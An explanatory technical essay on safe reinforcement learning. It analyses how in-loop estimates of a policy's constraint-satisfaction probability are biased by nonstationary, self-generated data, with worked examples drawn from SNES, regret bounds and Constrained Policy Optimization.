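# Estimating a learning system's safety from data its own changing policy generates

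## What is being estimated, and from whose data

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trial. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint, such as a limit on how often a robot may hit something. Counting the practice runs that exceeded the limit is the obvious way to check whether a learner respects it. The count is hard to interpret because the learner's behaviour kept changing during practice, and in many algorithms the count itself helps determine the next change.

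This section defines its terms with a small example from *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021). Belzner and Wirsing trained a simulated agent on a task called Obstacle Run, in which the agent and an obstacle each start in a random cell of a five-by-five grid. At every step the agent stays put or moves one cell, and the obstacle does the same at random. The agent has to reach one corner and loses a point of reward for each step, so short routes score best. A collision occurs whenever the two share a cell.

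A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions, usually written π, or θ for the parameters that define it. In Obstacle Run, θ is the set of weights of a small neural network that maps the two positions to one of five moves. An *episode* is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, which here is either arrival at the corner or the fiftieth step. The *cost* is a number that the simulator records whenever the agent violates the constraint, summed over the episode. Belzner and Wirsing allowed a few free collisions (one in some experiments, four in others). It is simpler to allow none, so that a single collision makes the episode a failure.

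The *satisfaction probability*, p(θ), is the chance that an episode under policy θ contains no violation, or equivalently has zero cost. We do not observe p(θ) directly, only episodes that each satisfy or violate the constraint.

### Two ways to write the constraint

In Obstacle Run, Belzner and Wirsing required a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9. With R for the total reward of an episode and p_req for the required probability, the decision problem is:

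maximise E[R] over θ, subject to p(θ) ≥ p_req.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers all the steps of an episode at once. A more common version bounds the average cost C instead:

maximise E[R] over θ, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats the average-cost version as the standard formulation of safe learning. Both versions are constrained Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states and actions, a rule for how one state follows another, a reward, and a cost with a limit on it. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the average-cost version to the cost having the same structure as the reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the reward R and the cost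 C by maximising R − λC, where λ, the *penalty weight* or Lagrange multiplier, sets how strongly cost counts against reward.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two constraints are not equivalent. We invented two policies to illustrate the difference. A hasty policy collides exactly once in 10% of its episodes and never in the rest, so its satisfaction probability is 0.90 and its expected cost is 0.1. A cautious policy avoids the obstacle in 98% of its episodes, but in each of the remaining 2% it gets stuck beside the obstacle and collides twenty times. Its satisfaction probability is 0.98 and its expected cost is 0.4. A limit of d = 0.1 on expected cost admits the hasty policy and rules out the cautious one, even though the cautious one collides in far fewer episodes.

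An inequality that Wachi and colleagues give ties the two together:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

So a designer who holds the expected number of violations to 1 − p_req also satisfies the chance constraint, but rules out policies like the cautious one. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as the more lenient of the two, which is right when d is large, but at d = 1 − p_req the inequality makes it the stricter one. Many formulations, including Tomashevskiy's, also discount later violations by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step fifty counts for only about 0.6 (our arithmetic). The inequality applies to the undiscounted count and does not carry over directly to the discounted sum.

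### How a policy determines its own data

An estimate of p(θ) needs episodes, and the policy has a hand in producing them. Mestres and colleagues list the three ingredients of the distribution over episodes: the distribution of starting states, the policy, and the environment's transition rule. Write ρ for the starting distribution and T for the transition rule. The probability of an episode that begins in state s₀, continues with action a₀, leads to s₁ and so on is then

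P_θ(episode) = ρ(s₀) · π_θ(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π_θ(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

and p(θ) is the sum of these probabilities over all the episodes with zero cost. Belzner and Wirsing write m(θ) for the whole distribution, where m stands for the environment.

The policy's term appears at every step of that product, so changing θ changes both what the agent does in a given cell and which cells it reaches. If the agent in Obstacle Run learns to keep to the left wall, it will stop producing evidence about collisions in the middle of the grid. In reinforcement learning, the training data therefore change as the agent learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A photograph of a cat stays in the training set, with the same label, however the classifier changes.

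*On-policy* data come from the policy under evaluation, and *off-policy* data come from some other policy. This distinction matters whenever somebody reuses old episodes. An update to θ makes yesterday's on-policy episodes off-policy for evaluating the new policy, even though the stored record has not changed.

### Counting episodes from a fixed policy

If θ stays fixed while the policy runs repeatedly, each episode is a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no experiment with a fixed chance p(θ) of success. After s satisfying and v violating episodes, the plain estimate of p(θ) is the frequency s/(s+v). Mestres and colleagues note that averages over independent episodes of one policy are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the whole set of episodes.

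A frequency alone gives no idea of how far to trust it. Three satisfying episodes out of three give 100%, and so do three thousand out of three thousand. Belzner and Wirsing therefore compute a Bayesian posterior, a distribution that spreads belief over all possible values of p in the light of the counts. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is the Beta distribution

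p | s, v ~ Beta(s+1, v+1),

whose density is proportional to pˢ(1−p)ᵛ. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) uses the same formula for simulation runs. The confidence that the policy meets its requirement is the share of this distribution that lies above p_req:

c = P(p > p_req | s, v).

As an illustration, again using our own arithmetic, let p_req = 0.9. Before the first episode, c is 0.1, because a tenth of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.9. If 95 out of 100 episodes then satisfy the constraint, the frequency is 0.95, which is above p_req, but c is about 0.946, below the 0.98 that Belzner and Wirsing asked for. With 950 out of 1,000, the frequency is the same, but c exceeds 0.999. If no episode violates the constraint, 37 episodes are enough to bring c above 0.98.

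The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, meaning that the outcome of one episode does not affect the chances in another and that the same p applies to every episode. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, say that such sampling is imperative for their method to be correct. Their method also decides by counting the simulated runs that satisfy a requirement. Their case study was a fault-tolerant fuel control system, which does not learn. Its thousandth simulated run follows the same probabilities as its first, so little is lost by making the assumption.

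The formula uses only the two totals s and v, so fifty violations followed by 950 clean episodes give exactly the same posterior as fifty violations scattered evenly among a thousand episodes. This is correct if θ never changed, because the order then carries no information about p. But if θ was changing, as it does while a system is learning, the formula discards what may be the most informative part of the record.

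### The two-way loop

An *in-loop estimate* is one that a learner makes during learning, from data that its own changing policies produced. Belzner and Wirsing describe how theirs errs in two directions in the limitations section of their 2021 paper.

In Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm, the policy and the estimate of its safety form a feedback loop. The policy changes during learning, so the episodes behind the estimate come from a nonstationary process, one whose distribution shifts as the data is collected. The algorithm uses its current confidence to set the balance between reward and cost in the next update, so a high estimate pushes the policy toward reward and a low one pushes it toward caution. Belzner and Wirsing ask readers to interpret estimates made during learning with care because the degree of nonstationarity may severely affect their validity, but they put no bound on the error.

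The loop violates both parts of the assumption. The episodes no longer share one distribution, because θ differs among them. They are also not independent, because the outcomes of early episodes help determine the θ that generates later ones. For example, a run of lucky escapes in the first hundred episodes can lead to a riskier policy in the next hundred. Because luck in the sample helped determine the policies, we cannot treat the record as a sample from some "average policy" picked in advance and expect the errors to cancel.

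Belzner and Wirsing exempt *a posteriori verification* from the warning. The term means testing one policy, frozen after learning, on fresh episodes that it generates itself. They hold that the loop does not affect such tests because the tests concern a "stationary CMDP and policy" (CMDP is short for constrained Markov decision process). Their reasoning seems sound, however θ was reached and however often unreliable estimates influenced it during learning. Once θ is frozen and the counts restart from zero, every new episode is a draw from the same m(θ), and the new counts cannot change θ.

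However, the exemption requires the environment to stay fixed as well as the policy. Belzner and Wirsing recognise this elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that verification results from before a system goes into operation stay valid if the data distribution stays the same at runtime.

### Three sources of change

In the notation above, episode k comes from m_k(θ_k), and both m_k and θ_k can change from one episode to the next. They can change for three reasons, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish.

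**The learner's own updates** change θ_k. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) notes that the training distribution shifts continuously even when the environment's dynamics are fixed. In Obstacle Run, for example, the obstacle follows the same random rule in every episode, so any shift in the training distribution comes from the agent.

Because the policy is fixed between updates, *Where to Intervene* (2025) treats the data from each interval as stationary. An estimator that used only the latest batch would satisfy the assumption behind the Beta formula, but it might have too little data. Twenty episodes without a violation give a confidence of about 0.89 that p exceeds 0.9 (our arithmetic), well short of 0.98. The severity of this problem depends on how much data the system collects between updates. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026)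 describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, with a deployment and data-collection cycle of one and a half to two hours. After each update, the earlier user data are stale for computing the next one accurately, and they are equally stale for any safety count. A system of that size can discard old data and still have tens of millions of new requests per cycle. Developers of a robot that completes only twenty episodes between updates have a strong incentive to keep the old ones, because the latest batch is so small.

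**Drift in the environment** changes m_k whatever the agent does. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call this passive nonstationarity in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. Behdin and colleagues give seasonal variation, ageing hardware, market shifts and new regulations as examples. In Obstacle Run, an example would be replacing the obstacle with a faster one halfway through. Even a frozen policy's satisfaction probability can differ between January and July.

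**The environment's reaction to the policy** changes m_k because of what the agent did. Chandak and colleagues call this active nonstationarity, or hybrid nonstationarity when drift is also present. They illustrate it with a toy robot that either walks, for a reward of 8, or runs, for a reward of 10, each day. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's returns from both gaits, so running is better on any single day but worse in the long run. If the robot mostly ran while the data were collected, the estimated performance of walking also declines, and extrapolating that decline predicts damage that walking would not have caused.

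The term "active nonstationarity" can mislead. Tomashevskiy defines it as change "caused by the learning agent itself", which could include motor wear as easily as a parameter update. Chandak and colleagues set aside, as a separate subject, change that arises from the learning algorithm when the underlying problem is stationary. Their distinction is more useful for a safety estimate because stopping the updates immediately ends the change due to learning but may do nothing about motor wear.

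Whether freezing the policy also keeps the environment fixed depends on how the environment reacts. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) models the environment as a function M(π) of the policy in use. For example, a traffic-routing policy changes congestion and then has to operate in the traffic it has caused. In that model the environment responds to the current policy alone, so a frozen policy faces a fixed environment, and counting its episodes is again a valid way to estimate its safety. The toy robot's environment instead depends on accumulated wear, which a frozen policy keeps adding to as it runs. If worn motors also made collisions more likely, each test episode would lower the satisfaction probability that the test was meant to measure.

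## Pooling episodes from a policy that keeps changing

Even in a fixed environment, a learner's own updates keep changing its satisfaction probability. A learner that runs θ₁ in its first episode, θ₂ in its second and so on up to θₙ can still add up its satisfying and violating episodes and put the totals into the Beta formula. The formula will return a confidence, but for the wrong quantity. Episode k satisfies the constraint with probability p(θₖ), so the expected frequency of satisfying episodes is

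p̄ₙ = [p(θ₁) + p(θ₂) + … + p(θₙ)] / n.

p̄ₙ is the average satisfaction probability over all the policies so far, but the developer wants to know p(θₙ), the satisfaction probability of the latest one. Although early outcomes influence later policies, the result still holds if p̄ₙ means the average over the policies that the learner actually ran.

In an invented example, each update trades a little caution for reward, so p falls evenly from 0.95 to 0.75 over 1,000 episodes. The requirement p_req is 0.85. We calculated the figures below by assuming that satisfying episodes occur in exactly the expected numbers.

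| Episode | True p of the current policy | Pooled average | Stated confidence that p > 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 730 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The policy stops meeting the requirement at episode 500, when the pooled confidence is close to 1. The confidence stays at or above 0.98, a level a developer might require, until about episode 730. At episode 800 the policy violates the constraint in 21% of its episodes, but the formula still gives a 94% chance that the violation rate is under 15%.

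Collecting more data makes this worse. If the same decline takes 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000, then four fifths of the way through, the true value is again 0.79 and the pooled average is again 0.87. The central 95% of the posterior has shrunk from roughly 0.85–0.89 to 0.86–0.88, and the confidence that p exceeds 0.85 is now above 0.999. The interval measures sampling error only, so it tightens around p̄ₙ however far p(θₙ) has moved away. (A confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often one looks, would close in on the same average.)

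The error changes sign when the policy improves. A learner that used to collide constantly and now rarely does has a pooled average below its current p, because the early failures stay in the total.

### Windows and forgetting

An obvious repair is to count only the last w episodes. Write δ for the change in p per episode, which is 0.0002 in the example. The episodes in the window are on average about w/2 episodes old, so the windowed frequency is off by about δw/2. Its variance is about p(1−p)/w, and the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

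MSE(w) ≈ (δw/2)² + p(1−p)/w.

Lengthening the window raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length, w = (2p(1−p)/δ²)^(1/3), or about 200 episodes at episode 800. The table shows the trade-off at episode 800, again by our own calculation. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Window w | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
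|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 800 (everything) | 0.080 | 0.012 | 0.081 |

The 200-episode window contains about 162 satisfying episodes, which gives the learner a confidence of about 0.05 that p exceeds 0.85. The full record gave a confidence of 0.94 at the same moment.

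The learner can instead multiply both counts by 0.99 after every episode, so that an old episode loses weight gradually rather than dropping out all at once. The bias and variance are close to those of the 200-episode window.

A short window can rarely certify a policy. At least 181 of 200 episodes must be satisfying for the confidence to reach 0.98, so a policy with a true p of 0.87 will usually fail. The best window length also depends on δ, the rate at which p changes, and both δ and p are unknown to the learner. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 940 episodes. Learning can also change p abruptly. If one bad update lowers p from 0.95 to 0.75, the 200-episode window still averages 0.85 a hundred episodes later.

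### How SNES turns counts into updates

Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), the algorithm that Belzner and Wirsing tested on Obstacle Run, uses a count of this kind in its learning rule. Evolutionary strategies improve a policy by trying random variations of it, without computing gradients through the neural network. A round of SNES goes as follows.

1. The algorithm makes N = 20 copies of the current parameters θ and adds different random noise to each, giving θ + ε₁ to θ + ε₂₀.
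2. Each copy runs one episode. The algorithm records its reward, its cost and whether it satisfied the constraint.
3. The outcomes go into the counts s and v, and the Beta formula turns the counts into the confidence c.
4. The confidence sets a weight, λ = max(0, c − c_req) / (1 − c_req), where c_req is the required confidence.
5. The algorithm rescales the twenty rewards to mean zero and unit standard deviation, and does the same with the twenty costs. It then moves θ toward the noise of the copies with high reward, in proportion to λ, and away from the noise of the copies with high cost, in proportion to 1 − λ.

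In SNES, λ multiplies the reward and 1 − λ multiplies the cost, so a larger λ puts less weight on cost, the opposite of its effect in R − λC. With c_req at 0.98, a confidence of 0.98 or less gives λ = 0, and the update only reduces cost. A confidence of 0.99 gives equal weights, and the weight on cost falls to 0 as confidence approaches 1. The weighting therefore shifts from cost alone to reward alone within the last two percentage points of confidence, where the pooled count in the worked example was most misleading.

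The counted episodes all come from perturbed copies of the central policy θ, but Belzner and Wirsing later freeze and verify θ itself. The data would therefore be off-policy for θ even if the algorithm used only the latest round. This could make the estimate of θ's safety too low or too high. Noise may make a careful policy less careful, so that the copies collide more often than θ would. In a task that rewards staying close to a hazard, noise may also make the copies worse at staying close, and so safer than θ.

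### Does SNES keep its old counts?

How much the pooling problem affects SNES depends on whether SNES keeps counts from earlier rounds, which the published pseudocode leaves unclear. The version in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* sets the counts of satisfying episodes (s) and violations (v) to zero once, before learning begins. Each round then adds its satisfying episodes to s and updates v by the rule v ← v + N − s.

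If s is a running total, the rule soon fails. Suppose 18 of the 20 copies satisfy the constraint in each of the first two rounds. After the first round, s = 18 and v = 2, which is correct. After the second, s = 36 and v = 2 + 20 − 36 = −14, and the Beta distribution is undefined for a count of −14.

If both counts restart every round, the rule is correct, but the agents could not have learned to pursue the reward, which Belzner and Wirsing report they did. Twenty clean episodes are too few to reach 0.98 for a requirement of 0.9, as the previous section showed, and they give only 0.967 for a requirement of 0.85 (our arithmetic). The weight λ would therefore stay at zero, and reward would never influence the policy.

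The most likely reading seems to be that the counts are a running total and the rule for v is misprinted. This fits their description of the confidence as based on "observations made in the learning process so far". However, they also built a simpler variant for comparison that estimates the satisfaction probability as s/N, which makes sense only if s restarts each round, though another version of the paper divides by the number of episodes instead. Counts that went back two or three rounds would also fit the results, and the published description does not settle which reading is correct.

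The answer matters because running totals change very slowly once many episodes have accumulated. Suppose SNES has counted 30,000 episodes, 87% of which satisfied the constraint, and the copies' probability of satisfying it then drops to 0.75, below the required 0.85. We calculate that the confidence would stay above 0.98 for about another 4,600 episodes, or 230 updates. If SNES counted only the last two or three rounds, the confidence would fall within a few updates.

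### In-loop confidence against frozen tests

Belzner and Wirsing ran SNES on two tasks and, unusually, recorded both kinds of estimate. Every 1,000 episodes (50 updates), they froze the current policy and tested it outside the learning loop. Each test stopped when the confidence reached 0.98 in either direction or after 1,000 episodes. They repeated each experiment five times.

In the first task, Particle Dance, an agent must follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without coming within a distance of 0.1. It controls its own acceleration in a square arena for 50 steps, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from the particle. As in Obstacle Run, the agent was allowed one or four free collisions. The required probability of satisfying the constraint was 0.85, and training lasted 60,000 episodes. An untrained agent usually satisfies the constraint because it follows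 the particle too poorly to hit it, but reward and safety conflict as the agent improves.

The in-loop confidence stayed mostly above the required 0.98, and the proportion of satisfying episodes settled just above 0.85. Results from the frozen tests were less consistently good. Confidence in the frozen policies increased during training, so the earlier ones did worse than the later ones, and Belzner and Wirsing warn that SNES may still produce policies that violate the specification. Safe early episodes would produce a gap between the in-loop and frozen results if they kept the count of satisfying episodes high while the policy took more risks. A difference between the noisy copies and the central policy would also produce one, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

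The closeness of the in-loop figures to their targets is also weak evidence of safety. SNES gives more weight to reward when the confidence is above 0.98 and none when it is below, so it adjusts the policy until the recorded figures meet their targets. This could happen even if the figures were poor measurements of the policy's actual safety.

Obstacle Run, where training lasted 20,000 episodes, produced the opposite error. Untrained agents usually violate the constraint in this task, and Belzner and Wirsing found that early in learning the agent underestimated its ability to satisfy the constraint, compared with the frozen tests. Later policies satisfied it easily, because taking the shortest route to the corner also reduces the time spent near the obstacle.

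Our own example shows how long such an underestimate can last. Suppose that half of the first 1,000 episodes violate the constraint and that p then jumps to 0.97 and stays there. With running totals, it takes about 6,500 more episodes for the confidence that p exceeds the required 0.9 to reach 0.98. Testing the same policy while it is frozen would take about 100 episodes, since 97 satisfying episodes out of 100 give a confidence of 0.99. In Obstacle Run the underestimate was fairly harmless, as it only made the algorithm attend to cost for longer than necessary. A declining policy produces an overestimate, which is more dangerous because SNES responds by giving more weight to reward.

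Belzner and Wirsing also compared SNES with the simpler variant, which sets λ from the estimated frequency and ignores the estimate's uncertainty. Over twelve repetitions on Particle Dance, the variant satisfied the constraint by a wider margin than necessary and earned less reward. They take this as support for using a confidence. Part of the difference may come from the formula for λ. If 86% of 30,000 pooled episodes satisfy a requirement of 85%, the variant's λ is 0.07, while the SNES confidence, and therefore its λ, is practically 1 (our arithmetic, assuming running totals). SNES collects more reward by working closer to the limit, so it depends more heavily on the count being right.

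The five repetitions limit what one can conclude from these results, which are averages over the runs with a band for their spread. An average confidence of 0.8 could mean five doubtful policies, or four good ones and one bad one.

### Violations that cancel

The same averaging turns up in the theory of constrained learning, where it affects the guarantee as well as the estimate. Theorists often measure a learner by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of a standard over K episodes. For an average-cost constraint with limit d, write Cₖ for the expected cost of the policy in episode k. There are two ways to add up the violations:

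- with cancellation: Σ (Cₖ − d)
- without cancellation: Σ max(Cₖ − d, 0)

Suppose the cost limit d is 0.1 and the policies alternate between an expected cost of 0.2 and an expected cost of zero, which can happen when the penalty weight swings back and forth. The average cost is 0.1, so the first sum is zero after any even number of episodes. The second sum grows by 0.1 every other episode and reaches 50 after a thousand episodes. The learner would fully satisfy a guarantee on the first sum alone, even though half of its policies have twice the permitted cost.

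Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observed that all known bounds for algorithms of this type with fixed-length episodes allowed such cancellation. They do not consider the behaviour safe in practice. This is hard to dispute if the constraint is on collisions, because a robot's extra caution on Tuesday does not help the person it hit on Monday. If the constraint is on fuel or money, a budget over the whole period may be enough, in which case cancellation is harmless.

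*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that the sum without cancellation, which it calls "hard" violation regret, is always at least as large as the sum with cancellation. An algorithm that keeps the hard sum at zero therefore also satisfies the weaker criterion, but the reverse does not hold. The hard sum is based on each policy's expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit even when the sum is zero.

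### Deploying a random mixture

The average is defensible if the developer deploys a mixture of the policies. Suppose the developer keeps every policy from training and, at the start of each episode in use, picks one at random with equal probability. This procedure is itself a policy. Its satisfaction probability is exactly p̄ₙ, and its expected cost is the average of the individual expected costs. The pooled count then estimates the right number, and cancellation is no longer an error. In the worked example, a mixture of the first 800 policies has a satisfaction probability of 0.87, so it meets the requirement of 0.85 even though the latest policy does not.

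*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses a mixture for a related purpose. Its basic algorithm rotates through a small set of M policies, and its bound on violations lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. To obtain a bound without this cancellation, the paper replaces the rotation with a random draw that selects policy m with probability αₘ. Every episode in a given stretch then comes from the same mixture, whose expected violation is small, and the total without cancellation grows no faster than √K·log K. If the draw uses the same proportions as the rotation, each policy runs as often as before on average, so the expected number of collisions does not change. The bound improves because each episode's violation is now calculated for a compliant mixture instead of for a single policy that may not comply.

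The reply works only if the developer deploys the mixture itself, drawing a new policy for each episode. Drawing one policy and keeping it is a mistake. In the worked example, 300 of the first 800 policies fall below 0.85, so a single draw has a 37.5% chance of putting a non-compliant policy into permanent use. Averaging the parameters is also a mistake, because a neural network with the average of 800 sets of weights is a new policy with its own satisfaction probability, and nobody has run an episode with it. In SNES, the pooled count would describe a mixture of up to 60,000 noisy copies, each of which ran once.

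Developers also have reason to prefer the last policy because they trained it to be better than the earlier ones. A mixture still sometimes runs the clumsy policies from the start of training.

### Guarantees for each policy, or for the last one

Later work has tried to remove the need for averaging. Müller and colleagues gave an algorithm whose total violations, counted without cancellation, grow roughly as √K, as does its shortfall in reward. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√K. The algorithm is for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. It is model-based, meaning that it learns the environment's transition rule and uses it to work out how a policy would do. Observations of what an action does in a given state remain valid after the policy changes, so a model-based learner can pool them without the bias described above.

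A bound on the total excess does not show which policies exceeded the limit. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the total excess over 10,000 episodes is 100. Every policy might exceed the limit by 0.01, or a hundred of them might exceed it by 1, and the policy the developer is about to deploy could be one of those hundred.

Last-iterate convergence addresses this gap, because the policies themselves approach the best permissible policy and the latest one becomes both good and nearly compliant. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves it for a method that updates the policy and the penalty weight together, with a regularisation term that damps both. In the proof, the distance to the solution of the regularised problem shrinks by a constant factor (1 − ητ) at every step, where η is the step size and τ the strength of the regularisation, until it reaches a floor that grows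 with η/τ. Smaller steps lower the floor but take longer to reach it. The paper also suggests that in practice one may rule out cancellation for the constraint and allow it for the reward. That seems sensible, because a safe day does not make up for an injury the way a good day's earnings can make up for a bad day's.

The convergence proof in *Truly No-Regret Learning* assumes an oracle that gives the exact expected reward and cost of any policy, for instance because the true model is known. A learner that estimates these values from its own episodes has no such oracle. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) works with estimated values and combines regularisation with safety margins that shrink over time. Its bound on the distance from the solution includes a term for the errors in the estimated values of the policies that the learner ran. The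 weight on each error decays exponentially with the number of later updates, much as in the forgetting scheme above, so the errors that matter most are those for the newest policies, which have had the least time to generate data of their own.

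## Predicting a new policy's violations from an old policy's data

A learner that has just computed an update has episodes from the old policy but none from the new one, so no choice of window helps. To find out in advance whether the update will break the constraint, the learner has to predict the new policy's cost from the old policy's behaviour. There is an exact formula for the difference in cost between the two policies, but old data cannot supply one of its terms.

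### The performance difference identity

Write π for the old policy, π′ for the new one and cₜ for the cost at step t. The expected discounted cost of a policy is J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onward under the old policy. The *advantage* A(s,a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy:

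A(s,a) = E[c + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. The name comes from work on rewards. For a cost, a positive advantage is bad news.

Now let the new policy run for an episode, and score each state it reaches with the old policy's V.

1. Add up γᵗ[γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] over all the steps. Every V after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −V(s₀) is left.
2. Add the discounted costs to both sides, which gives Σ γᵗ[cₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗcₜ − V(s₀).
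3. Average over the new policy's episodes. The right side becomes J(π′) − J(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states and V(s₀) averages to J(π). On the left, each bracket averages to A(sₜ,aₜ).

The result is the performance difference identity. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it with d_π′, the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state:

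J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)], with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′.

They credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The identity is exact, however much the two policies differ. The learner can estimate A from old episodes, and it knows the action probabilities of π′ because it has just computed them. But it does not know d_π′, the states that the new policy will visit. For this reason, Tangri and Calliess (2026) say in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* that the new policy's cost cannot be calculated from the old policy's episodes alone.

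### Keeping the old states

The usual way round this is to draw the states from d_π instead, which the old episodes do represent, and leave the rest of the formula alone:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π′.

L is a *surrogate*, a stand-in that the learner can compute. In an example we invented, a delivery robot picks a clear or a crowded aisle, and in the crowded aisle it then drives slowly or fast. Driving fast there causes one collision, which has a cost of 1. Nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. The old policy picks the crowded aisle with probability 0.1 and drives fast in it with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.01. An update then raises both probabilities to the same new value.

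| New value of both probabilities | True expected cost | Surrogate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0120 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The surrogate counts the extra visits to the crowded aisle at the old collision rate, and the faster driving at the old visit rate. It omits the product of the changes in these two rates, so making both changes forty times as large makes the error 1,600 times as large. If the robot visited the crowded aisle more often but drove more carefully there, the product would be negative and the surrogate would overestimate collisions.

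In general, the old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, so a slightly different policy has a slightly non-zero average advantage. It also visits slightly different states. The surrogate's error comes from the product of these two small changes, so it is negligible for a tiny update. Achiam and colleagues therefore describe the surrogate as correct to first order around the old policy.

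### The bound of Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on this surrogate, limits the size of each update. It looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most d and whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies is at most δ. (In this section, δ is unrelated to the drift rate in the windowing example.) KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Changing a 50–50 choice to 57–43 gives a divergence of about 0.01.

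Achiam and colleagues first show that the surrogate understates the new policy's cost by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. Here ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Pinsker's inequality then says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), and 2√(δ/2) equals √(2δ). Hence

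J(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) turns a per-step average into an episode total. The other arises because a changed action can alter every later state.

With a cost limit d of 25, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the slack on top of d is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140 (our arithmetic). But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100. The bound of 165 therefore holds for every policy, including one that violates the constraint at every step. An ε of 0.1 is not pessimistic either, since ε reaches 1 if, in even one state, the new policy's actions add one expected collision. Cutting the slack to 2.5, a tenth of the limit, would take a δ of about 0.000003 with ε unchanged. Shortening the horizon helps far more. With the original δ and ε, lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the slack to about 1.3, when the maximum total cost is 10.

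The bound is also hard to check from data. ε is a maximum over all states, including states the old policy never reached, so old episodes are not enough to determine it. The KL limit is an average over the states the old policy did visit. If the old policy spends one step in a thousand in the crowded aisle, the new policy can have a divergence of 10 there, an enormous change, and still meet an average limit of 0.01. Hazardous states are often rare under a policy that has learned some caution, so the limit restrains the update least in the states where predicting cost is most important.

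Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would satisfy the original constraint at every step, by adding a divergence penalty to the predicted cost. They did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice when γ is close to 1. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) uses the same factor of 1/(1−γ)² to bound the reward lost when a filter overrides a policy's unsafe actions, but with the worst KL divergence in any state instead of the average. Such bounds explain why small updates are safer than large ones, but at ordinary settings they do not certify any particular policy.

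### Violations in practice

The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves its update problem exactly. The practical version of CPO replaces the surrogates with linear approximations and estimates everything from a batch of episodes. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can still produce a policy over the limit, in which case the algorithm makes an update aimed only at reducing cost. They also add a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

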